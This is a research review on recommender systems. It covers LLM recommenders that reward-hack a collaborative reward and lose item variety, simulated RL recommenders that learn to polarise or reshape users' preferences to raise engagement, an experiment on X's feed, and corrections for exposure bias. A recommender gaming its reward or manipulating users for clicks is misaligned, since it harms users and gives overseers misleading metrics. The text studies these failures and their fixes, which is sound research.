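Researchers outside the platforms have no live users to learn from, so many build recommenders from small open language models and public data, such as Amazon reviews, and train them to predict the next item in a person's history. The simplest reward is 1 if the model generates that item and 0 otherwise. Even a wrong item that was nearly right gets 0, so several teams have tried a more detailed reward, taken from a conventional recommender that scores every item for every user. They call it a collaborative reward, after collaborative filtering, which infers one person's tastes from the histories of many.

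Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) released *MiniOneRec*, an open-source recommender modelled on Kuaishou's. When they put scores from a conventional model called SASRec into the reward, accuracy dropped markedly. They suspected reward hacking, because the reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, saw the same pattern and measured how severe it could become. They trained one language model with four different rewards on Amazon's industrial and scientific products. The accuracy measure below has a maximum of 1 and gives more credit the higher the correct item appears among the top ten.

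| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct item, plus a penalty for confident mistakes | 0.126 |
| Correct item only | 0.122 |
| SASRec's score | 0.041 |
| Similarity in meaning to the correct item | 0.039 |

SASRec itself scored 0.081 on these data, so the language model that learned from SASRec's scores was about half as accurate. The scores contained enough information for a much better result, but the model learned an easier way to raise them than making more accurate recommendations.

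The reward for correct items resisted hacking because it is hard for a model to raise it without becoming more accurate. This protection is limited, because the reward still counts whatever the user did next as the right answer.

### Splitting the reward into two parts

Neither team established what the model was exploiting. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, examined a related problem, in which a model trained on such scores recommends fewer different items, and identified one part of the score as a contributor. They write the reward for user u and item i as

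r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

where m(i) is the item's average score across many users and ε(u, i) is the residual, the amount by which this user's score differs from that average. Only the residual says anything about the individual.

The researchers took a small language model that had already learned by imitation and trained it further with different rewards. The Beauty data, from Amazon reviews, cover 7,819 products and 15,750 test users. To measure variety, the researchers counted the different products that the model ranked first for at least one user. The hit rate is the share of users whose actual next product was among their ten recommendations.

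| Reward | Distinct first-ranked items | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.51% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% |
| Correct item, plus a penalty for confident mistakes | 1,659 | 8.76% |
| SASRec's full score | 837 | 8.43% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% |
| Residual only | 1,830 | 8.13% |

With the full score, about 480 products no longer ranked first for any user, while the hit rate barely changed. Li and colleagues call this exposure collapse. Random rewards left variety almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the collapse. SASRec put 3,407 different products first when it ranked them itself, so it was not simply recommending the same things to everyone.

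A product with a high item average earns a good reward for almost any user, so the model can gain by recommending it more widely without learning more about each user. When the model was trained on the average alone, its first recommendations to nearly 16,000 people came from just 32 products. The experiment does not show how much of the original fall came from the average, because the two parts may have different effects together than apart.

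Stronger optimisation made the collapse worse, as Goodhart's law would suggest. In a version of the model that used one token per product, the starting model ranked 857 distinct items first. Training on the full score reduced this to 776, 544 and 482 as the training steps got larger. Step size may help explain why Tan and colleagues saw accuracy itself collapse. Their steps were about thirty times larger than those behind the table above, and they also started from a model without the imitation stage. A common safeguard, the penalty for departing from the starting model, had little effect. Making it ten times stronger left 847 distinct items instead of 837.

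### Correcting the reward: an example with three items

Li and colleagues propose per-item centring, which subtracts each item's average score from its score. They estimate the averages once, from 4,000 user histories, and leave SASRec unchanged. A second version, standardisation, also divides by the standard deviation of the item's scores, because some items' scores vary much more between users than others'. A minimum divisor prevents tiny deviations from producing huge rewards.

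The invented numbers below show the effect for one user.

| | Score for this user | Average | Standard deviation | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 7.2 | 7.0 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Nail lamp | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| Beard oil | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

With the original scores, the shampoo has an advantage of +1.29 for the first user, and training makes it more likely. A second user likes the shampoo less than most people do, with scores of 6.6, 3.5 and 1.5. The shampoo still has the highest score, so training makes it more likely for this user too. After centring, the shampoo's advantage for the first user is −1.36, and the nail lamp has the highest advantage for both users. Standardisation puts the beard oil first for the first user, because a score 1.5 above average is more unusual for beard oil than a score 2.0 above average is for the lamp.

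The correction also removes useful information. People may score the shampoo highly because it is good, and the first user might be happiest with it. On the Beauty data, centring lowered the hit rate from 8.43% to 8.13%, a small but statistically significant loss. Subtracting only half of the average avoided this loss, giving a hit rate of 8.50% and 1,349 distinct items. In the other three combinations of data and identifiers that the researchers tested, full centring raised both variety and the hit rate compared with the uncorrected score.

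### Which measurements reveal the problem

In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, anyone who compared the reward with accuracy would have seen them diverge. Exposure collapse is harder to detect. Training two other language models on SASRec's scores raised the hit rate but cut the number of distinct first-ranked items by 23% and 41%. A team that tracked only accuracy would have launched either model as an improvement.

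Overall accuracy can hold steady even when a model does worse for some users, because it does well for those who want popular products. Li and colleagues found that, for users whose next product was of middling popularity, the hit rate fell after reinforcement learning from 3.46% to 3.15% on the Beauty data and from 1.23% to 0.54% on a sports products dataset. Standardised rewards raised these figures to 4.01% and 1.49%, both higher than before reinforcement learning. Breaking accuracy down by the target's popularity would therefore have exposed the damage, as would counting how many different items are ranked first for at least one user.

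These tests used logged data and language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they can't show whether live users would notice the difference. Variety alone would also be a poor target, since a random feed is also varied. In one test on the sports data, with a different conventional recommender supplying the scores, standardisation increased the number of distinct first-ranked items from 412 to 3,079 but cut the hit rate from 4.75% to 3.92%.

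## Feeds that change their users: simulations and the experiment on X

The models in the previous section earned higher rewards by choosing different items for the same users. A recommender can also increase its reward by changing its users. If they come to want what the platform has plenty of, or become more predictable, the same ranking model gets more clicks.

Self-induced shift is a distribution shift that a recommender causes through its effect on users or creators, unlike shifts with outside causes such as a pandemic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe two forms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A feed full of inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which changes who uses it. It may also increase the remaining readers' interest in such articles, which changes what they click. Either change can make the feed's predictions more accurate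 even if its model hasn't improved.

A feed can change its users even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so. For example, it can shift opinions purely as a side effect of promoting popular posts. Training might also strongly reward a system for changing people when the system has no way to do it. Experiments with real users can show whether people change, while the evidence on what training rewards comes mostly from simulations.

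### Why planning ahead can make influence pay

A recommender that optimises only the user's next response has little incentive to change the user's tastes, because the benefit comes later. A system that optimises the total reward over many recommendations can choose one that gets a poor response now if it leads to better responses later. The number of recommendations it takes into account is its planning horizon.

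Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who objects to conspiracy content. The first such recommendation is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at +100. If recommending nothing is worth 0, a run of H conspiracy recommendations is worth

−100 + 100 · (H − 1)

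A system that looks one step ahead loses by showing the first item, and one that looks two steps ahead breaks even. For a system that looks three or more steps ahead, the best plan is to convert Bob.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general version for a user with two states of mind, where the system can move the user from one to the other but not back. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, changing the user is always optimal over a long enough horizon. Any reward lost in influencing the user is lost only once, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.

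Optimizing over a short horizon removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

### A simulation of user tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy, the rule it uses to choose what to show, differs in any situation from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

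In one simulation, a recommender chooses among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user starts with a given chance of clicking a post from each source.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

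When simulated left-wing or right-wing users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked, so it has no direct access to the rule or the users' click probabilities.

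It learns by Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from choosing source a in situation s. After each recommendation, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

r + 0.999 · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the algorithm's estimate of the best total it can get from then on. A click 29 steps later still counts about 97% as much as an immediate one.

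Each user received 30 recommendations. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists do not polarise in this model, and the recommender showed them what they already liked. It also used the three-stage strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

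Suppose each right-wing post makes a strongly left-wing user 1.1 times as likely to click left-wing posts (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the click rate on left-wing posts would reach its 75% limit. With eight or fewer recommendations left, showing even one right-wing post would reduce the expected number of clicks.

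The recommender here does harm because it has accurately learned its influence on the user, whereas in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of an easily influenced user, harm arose because the designer underestimated that influence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that recommended the first ten posts at random and then only posts from the source with the highest click rate. It earned similar rewards, so a strategy of polarising users brought little extra engagement, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. The comparison is imperfect because random recommendations include some opposing posts, which also polarise users a little.

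The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists, but it provides little evidence of how often one exists on real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the model, which they describe as greatly simplified. The simulated users also cannot leave, however many unwelcome posts they see, so the second stage has less of a downside than it would on a real platform.

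### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A platform would want to know about such effects before launching a recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. From each history the model estimates the user's preferences, and from those it predicts the next choice.
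2. Simulate the new recommender. Let it recommend something, draw a choice from the model, add both to the history and repeat.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with ones that the designers consider safe.
4. Penalise the recommender during training for moving users away from these.

The team tried two versions of safe preferences. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was the "natural" preferences that the user would develop if the recommendations were random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. If u is a list of numbers describing the user's preferences and x describes the chosen item, the item's value is u · x. The distance from safety is then

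Σₜ (uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ)

An item adds to this distance if the user values it now but would not have valued it with the safe preferences.

The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that the recommender makes easy to satisfy. Users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so a recommender gains by shifting users towards those preferences. The table shows how much the chosen items were worth under each of the three sets of preferences, which the penalised versions weighted equally in training.

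| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next response only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next response only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have considered worthless. Optimising only the next response pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe standards.

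Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. With the penalty, engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, a loss few platforms would accept voluntarily. It was about 8% lower than with the traditional recommender, which optimised only the next response.

A real platform cannot observe preferences, so the team also trained and judged recommenders using only the learned model of users. The penalised system still came out ahead, but the model's estimate was least accurate for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the harmful system that was most important to catch. The model estimated that system's total across the three measures at 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. For the penalised system it estimated 15.15, close to the true 15.52.

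Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward influencing users' preferences, and that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways. Their method also requires a reasonable assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Penalizing all unfamiliar change would discourage good changes too, such as a new interest the user is glad to have found.

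### Incentives that training can reveal

Krueger and colleagues found that training a system to optimise only the next response does not reliably remove its incentive to plan ahead. They call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its performance. A change in the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive, so that the system learns to act on it.

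They tested this with a simple game in which a system plays each round against its own previous move. The table shows the reward in each case.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but a system that always cooperates earns more over time. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour because it means giving up reward now to create better conditions later, as the tampering recommender did in its second stage. A system that optimises only for the current round should defect.

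Systems with ordinary training almost always chose not to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each copy still optimised only the current round. A copy that happened to cooperate improved its own later rounds, so it scored well and was copied. Some systems failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, a version of Q-learning that ignored all future reward came to cooperate 80–90% of the time. It rarely changed its move, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards that came from cooperating in the previous round.

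The same training had a similar effect in a toy news recommender, which Krueger and colleagues judged on how accurately it predicted clicks. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and grew more or less loyal depending on how much they liked that topic. Some drift was therefore inevitable, but population-based training, which selects among copies of the recommender, made readers' interests change faster and further. It also made the recommender accurate sooner. In most runs a single type of reader eventually dominated the audience.

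As a remedy, the researchers moved each copy to a different environment after every step, so that another copy inherited any conditions it had created. This almost eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game but did not work in the news recommender.

### How far ahead live systems plan

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some large feeds optimise mainly for users' immediate responses. Neither X's ranking score nor the rewards that Kuaishou uses to train OneRec include a term for how a recommendation changes what the user does later.

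Some companies have experimented with longer horizons. Besides the work at YouTube, Carroll, Foote and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on training a very large short-video recommender to bring users back. For most platforms, the public record does not show whether the live system plans ahead, or how far.

Companies also choose between versions of a system by longer-term results, such as sessions at Instagram and seven-day retention at Kuaishou. This selection resembles the outer layer in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If users stay in the same group throughout an A/B test, a version that makes them easier to engage is credited with the added engagement, even if its ranking model predicts only the next click. This is an inference from how such tests work, and the companies do not report looking for this effect in their papers.

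### Which of a person's preferences should count?

Even a platform that could measure and predict every change in its users' preferences would have to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. When she later tells it to forget all that and order fast food, the assistant cannot respect both her earlier wishes and her current ones.

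A recommender that learns from engagement over many steps takes a side without anyone having chosen it. It maximises

Σₜ R(step t, judged by θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the user's preferences at step t. Since it judges each step by the preferences of the moment, it can raise the total by changing θₜ. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this objective with seven others and find a weakness in each.

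| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Value by the preferences held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Value by the final preferences | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Value by the initial preferences | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Value by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on these |
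| Value at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Value of the next response only | Can still reward clickbait |
| Value by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Improvements that no version of the person would reject | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

A system that serves users' initial preferences can make them miserable. In the paper's example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

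Nobody can tell manipulation from education by the numbers alone. If the feed had shown Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy videos, and he had dreaded them at first but come to love them, the values could still be −100 and +100, but many people would approve of the influence. Surveys do not avoid this problem, because respondents have already been using the feed. A person made angrier by the feed may sincerely say that they want angry posts.

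Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle the matter, but note that people help each other acceptably without one. Hoang similarly asks only for values good enough to avoid catastrophes. Even without a theory of personal identity, a platform can object to a feed that deliberately shows people what they hate so that they will click more on what they like.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

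Simulations cannot show whether real feeds change their users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after this period.

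About a quarter of them (1,206 people) had already been using the chronological feed, so the study contained two experiments. The first compared people in this group who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. The second compared people in the other group of 3,759 who switched it off with those who left it on. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
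|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on engagement and all four measures of attitudes, but switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table.

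An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The 95% confidence interval for the combined measure of attitudes runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be quite small. Answers to single questions differed by a few percentage points. For example, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who left it off.

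To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The feeds differed more in their sources than in their politics. News organisations supplied 11.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27.3% and 21.5% respectively.

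The experiment shows that the feed changed people's views, but not that this change improved the performance of X's system or that the system had learned to cause it. Promoting posts that get strong reactions could have had this effect without any planning. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the company's own preferences may also have contributed.

### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

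Gauthier and colleagues examined which accounts 2,387 participants followed to explain why switching the algorithm on made people more conservative but switching it off did not make them less so. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts.

This affects the chronological feed too, since it consists of posts from followed accounts. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of participants who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of participants who had left it off. Long-term users of the algorithm had probably built up similar lists of followed accounts before the study began, so switching the algorithm off left much of its influence in place.

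Following conservative accounts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Attitudes shifted on several questions, but only 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed any conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who left it off. The study also did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would have directly tested whether the effect lasts.

The two groups may also react differently to the same feed. The researchers assigned feeds at random within each group, but participants had chosen their own group. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not measure traits such as a desire for control. The algorithmic feed was also the default, so many chronological-feed users had probably used it before, and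 the experiment may not capture the effect of a first encounter.

The study also found no effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. These may be too stable to change in seven weeks, though Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down the feed did change feelings towards the other party. The study's effects on attitudes seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to be sure. The study covered one platform during one summer, and X has changed its algorithm since.

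### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Academics ran experiments with Meta during the 2020 US election and found no notable effect on political attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess, mentions two related experiments that reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources.

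The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook does not show that feed algorithms have little political influence, because it only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on attitudes on X either. Facebook's algorithm may never have changed people's views, or it may have changed them in ways that three months without it could not undo. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because no part of it switched the algorithm on for people who had been without it. The X experiment makes the second explanation more plausible but cannot confirm it for a different platform with a different algorithm.

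Studies in which people left Facebook offer some further support. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving during the 2020 election lowered people's reported support for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, unlike people who only change the feed setting. But they also lose much else, including messages from friends, so these studies cannot isolate the role of followed accounts.

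### Testing people whom a feed has already changed

The X experiment suggests that turning a recommender off for a random group and comparing them with everyone else can miss lasting effects. Both groups have spent years with the system and follow accounts it led them to, so the comparison measures only what changes when the system stops.

A better test would start with people who have not yet been exposed to the algorithm. A platform could give a random share of new users a chronological feed from the day they join, then compare their attitudes and the accounts they follow with those of other new users. It could also switch the algorithm on for some established users of the chronological feed, then off again later, to see which effects fade. The first experiment would be hard for outside researchers to run because they cannot control what new users see.

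Offline tests have a related weakness because their logs of past behaviour come from people whom earlier recommenders had already influenced. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, who hope to learn from such logs how preferences change, suggest using data from many different recommenders. That would help, but it would not show how the same people would have developed without a recommender.

If a platform discovers that a new ranking algorithm is harmful and goes back to the old one, its users will still follow the accounts they found through the new one. The behaviour of these changed users will then train the next model.

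## Biased training data: tests against randomly shown items

Even if a feed never changed its users, a log of their reactions would misrepresent them, because users can react only to items that the platform showed them or that they chose to see. Researchers call this distortion exposure bias.

Suppose 100 people could watch a film. Ten are genre fans who would rate it 5, and the other ninety would rate it 1. Each fan has a 90% chance of watching and rating the film, and each of the others has a 10% chance. On average, the log will contain nine ratings of 5 and nine of 1, so the observed mean is 3.0. If all 100 people rated it, the mean would be 1.4.

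Although every rating in this log is honest, the mean is wrong because people differ in propensity, the probability that a user's reaction to an item enters the data. Fans are a tenth of the audience but supply half the ratings, because their propensity is 0.9 and everyone else's is 0.1.

### Unseen items and regretted clicks

Ranking distorts the data further. Position bias arises because people pay more attention to the top of a list, and popularity bias arises because recommenders tend to show items that already have many clicks. The platform then collects most of its data on a few items.

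A missing click is also ambiguous. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, describe the usual model:

click = exposure × relevance

Both factors, whether the user saw the item and whether they like it, are 0 or 1. A user who didn't click may have seen the item and disliked it, or may not have seen an item they would have liked. LinkedIn reduces this ambiguity by training only on posts it has shown, but its log then contains no data about posts it hasn't shown.

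Clicks can mislead too, because people click on things that disappoint them. In *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained the same model with and without interactions that other feedback showed were unsatisfying, such as a purchase followed by a rating below 3. They tested both versions on satisfying interactions only. Including the unsatisfying ones in training reduced recall, the share of satisfying items that appeared in the top 20 recommendations, by 22% on a news dataset and 10% on Amazon books.

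They observed that noisy interactions tend to have larger prediction errors early in training, so their method ignores the clicks with the largest errors or gives them less weight. This improved recommendations in their tests, but clicks that reflect unusual tastes are also hard to predict, so the method could discard some real preferences.

### How retraining creates a feedback loop

Suppose two videos are equally good, but one happens to get more clicks on its first day. A model trained on that day's log ranks it higher, so more people see it. The next log then contains more clicks on it, and the other video may never catch up.

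*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 users whose preferences never changed. At each step ten new items arrived and every user chose one item. The simulation multiplied the appeal of an item in position n by n^(−0.8), so the tenth item had about 16% of the appeal it would have had at the top. In one version the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and in the other it retrained at every step after the first ten.

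The researchers measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under perfect recommendations. After a single round of training, choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except a random one made choices too similar. The excess overlap grew over time without a matching benefit to users, and the users who benefited least generally had the most of it.

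Here the data alone narrowed people's choices, whereas the exposure collapse described earlier came from a flawed reward. In a later simulation, Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, found that retraining a recommender on its own results also made an item's popularity vary widely from run to run, so its success depended partly on luck.

The effect on a real platform may be smaller. In *ConAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 10% of Kuaishou's traffic to test a ranking model trained partly on randomly shown videos. The number of categories in which users showed a clear interest rose by 0.097%, and a measure of how much the feed concentrated on a few categories fell by 0.083%. Both changes were statistically significant but tiny. Either the feedback loop narrows interests only slightly at Kuaishou, or this correction undoes little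 of the narrowing.

The loop also distorts offline tests. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* describes earlier research on a randomised dataset, which found that tests on logged data favour new models that resemble the one that produced the logs. In these tests, a better recommender gets no credit for recommending items that the old one never showed.

### Correcting the film's rating

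Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug. In both cases researchers want to know what would have happened to people who did not get it. They borrowed a method called inverse-propensity scoring, which divides each observed value by its propensity:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ (observed rating / propensity)

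N counts everyone, including people who gave no rating. For the film this gives

(9 · 5/0.9 + 9 · 1/0.1) / 100 = (50 + 90) / 100 = 1.4

Each fan's rating now represents about 1.1 people, and each other rating represents ten. The same formula, applied to a model's prediction errors instead of the ratings, estimates the model's average error across all users and items. Engineers can then train the model to minimise that estimate.

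A platform that shows items with probabilities it has set itself knows the propensities. When users choose for themselves, engineers have to estimate them. They can predict from the characteristics of users and items which ratings will appear, or they can use a small random survey:

propensity of people who would give rating r = (share of logged ratings equal to r) · (share of people who rated) / (share of all people who would give r)

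For the film's fans, this is 0.5 · 0.18 / 0.1 = 0.9. The first two numbers come from the log, but the third has to come from people who rated the film because someone asked them to, whether or not they would have chosen it.

If engineers wrongly set the propensity of the other ninety people to 0.2, the estimate becomes

(50 + 45) / 100 = 0.95

This is below the lowest possible rating. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the result on the rating scale but gives 1.73. Both answers are wrong, but they are much closer to 1.4 than the uncorrected 3.0 is.

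### Small propensities and clipping

Even with the correct propensities, the estimate is right only on average, because the number of non-fans who rate the film varies by chance. Each non-fan who rates it moves the estimate by 0.1, and the typical error is about 0.3.

The problem gets much worse as propensities shrink. If non-fans had only a 1% chance of rating the film, there would be a 40% chance that none of them did, and the estimate would be about 0.5. With one rating from a non-fan it would be about 1.5, and with two about 2.5. The estimate would still average 1.4 over many possible logs, but a platform has only one. Large weights would also magnify a deliberately false rating, which a later section covers.

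A widely used remedy is clipping, which replaces each propensity p with max(p, M), where M is a chosen minimum (*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, 2026). With M = 0.02, each non-fan in the 1% case counts as 50 people instead of 100. The average estimate falls to 0.95, but the estimates vary so much less that the typical error shrinks by nearly a third.

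Clipping can also make the estimate less accurate. In the original example, where non-fans have a propensity of 0.1, setting a minimum of 0.2 has the same effect as the mistaken propensity above. The estimate again averages 0.95, and the typical error rises from about 0.3 to almost 0.5. An engineer would need to know the true mean to be sure whether clipping would help or hurt.

### Doubly robust estimators

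Another approach starts with a guess for every rating and uses the log to correct the guesses:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ [g + o · (r − g) / p]

Here g is the guess for one person, r is that person's rating, p is the estimated propensity, and o is 1 if the rating is in the log and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, explain that the result is right on average if either the guesses or the propensities are correct. Researchers therefore call the method doubly robust. The film shows how this works:

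| Guessed ratings | Propensity used for the ninety | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for fans, 1 for others (correct) | 0.2 (wrong) | 1.4 |
| 3 for everyone (wrong) | 0.1 (correct) | 1.4 |
| 3 for everyone (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) | 2.3 |

In the last row, the estimate is off by 0.9, twice the error of inverse-propensity scoring with the same wrong propensity. The mistake is easy to make because 3 is the average rating in the biased log.

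Guesses and propensities are often wrong at the same time. For example, a friend's recommendation can make someone more likely to watch a film and to enjoy it, but the platform may have no record of it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues simulated such hidden influences using film ratings. When the influences on watching and on rating were unrelated, the standard corrections did slightly better than a new method designed for hidden influences. When the correlation between the two was 0.6, every standard correction had a mean squared error above 3.2, compared with 1.5 for the new method. The new method had an advantage because the simulated influences followed the normal distribution it assumes.

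### Datasets with random or complete exposure

To test a correction, researchers need reactions to items that neither the user nor the recommender selected. They often use four datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary data | Data for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo R3 | 311,704 ratings by 15,400 people of songs they chose | 54,000 ratings: 5,400 people rated ten random songs each |
| Coat | 6,960 ratings: 290 people rated 24 coats they chose in a simulated shop | 4,640 ratings: the same people rated 16 random coats each |
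| KuaiRec | 12.5 million interactions between 7,176 users and 10,728 videos | 4.7 million interactions, covering 99.6% of the pairs between 1,411 users and 3,327 videos |
| KuaiRand | 322 million ordinary recommendations to 27,285 users | 1.2 million random insertions from a set of 7,583 videos |

The last two come from Kuaishou. For *KuaiRec*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) chose users and videos that already had many views in common, then spent 15 days inserting the videos each user had not seen into that user's feed. They acknowledge that this selection favours popular videos.

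In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one over about two weeks. They started with over 200,000 users but kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos. Although the videos were random, this rule probably favoured heavy users of the app.

### How much the corrections help

Schnabel and colleagues reported that inverse-propensity scoring reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo R3 and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat. For Yahoo, they estimated the propensities with 5% of the random ratings, which the uncorrected model did not have. For Coat, where the gain was much smaller, they used no random ratings.

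More recent studies test whether a model ranks liked items above disliked ones. The table gives the AUC on random or complete data; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 2025 figures come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. The 2026 figures come from *ConAlign*, which used a different base model and averaged the AUC over users, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test | No correction | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
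|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, 2025 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.768 |
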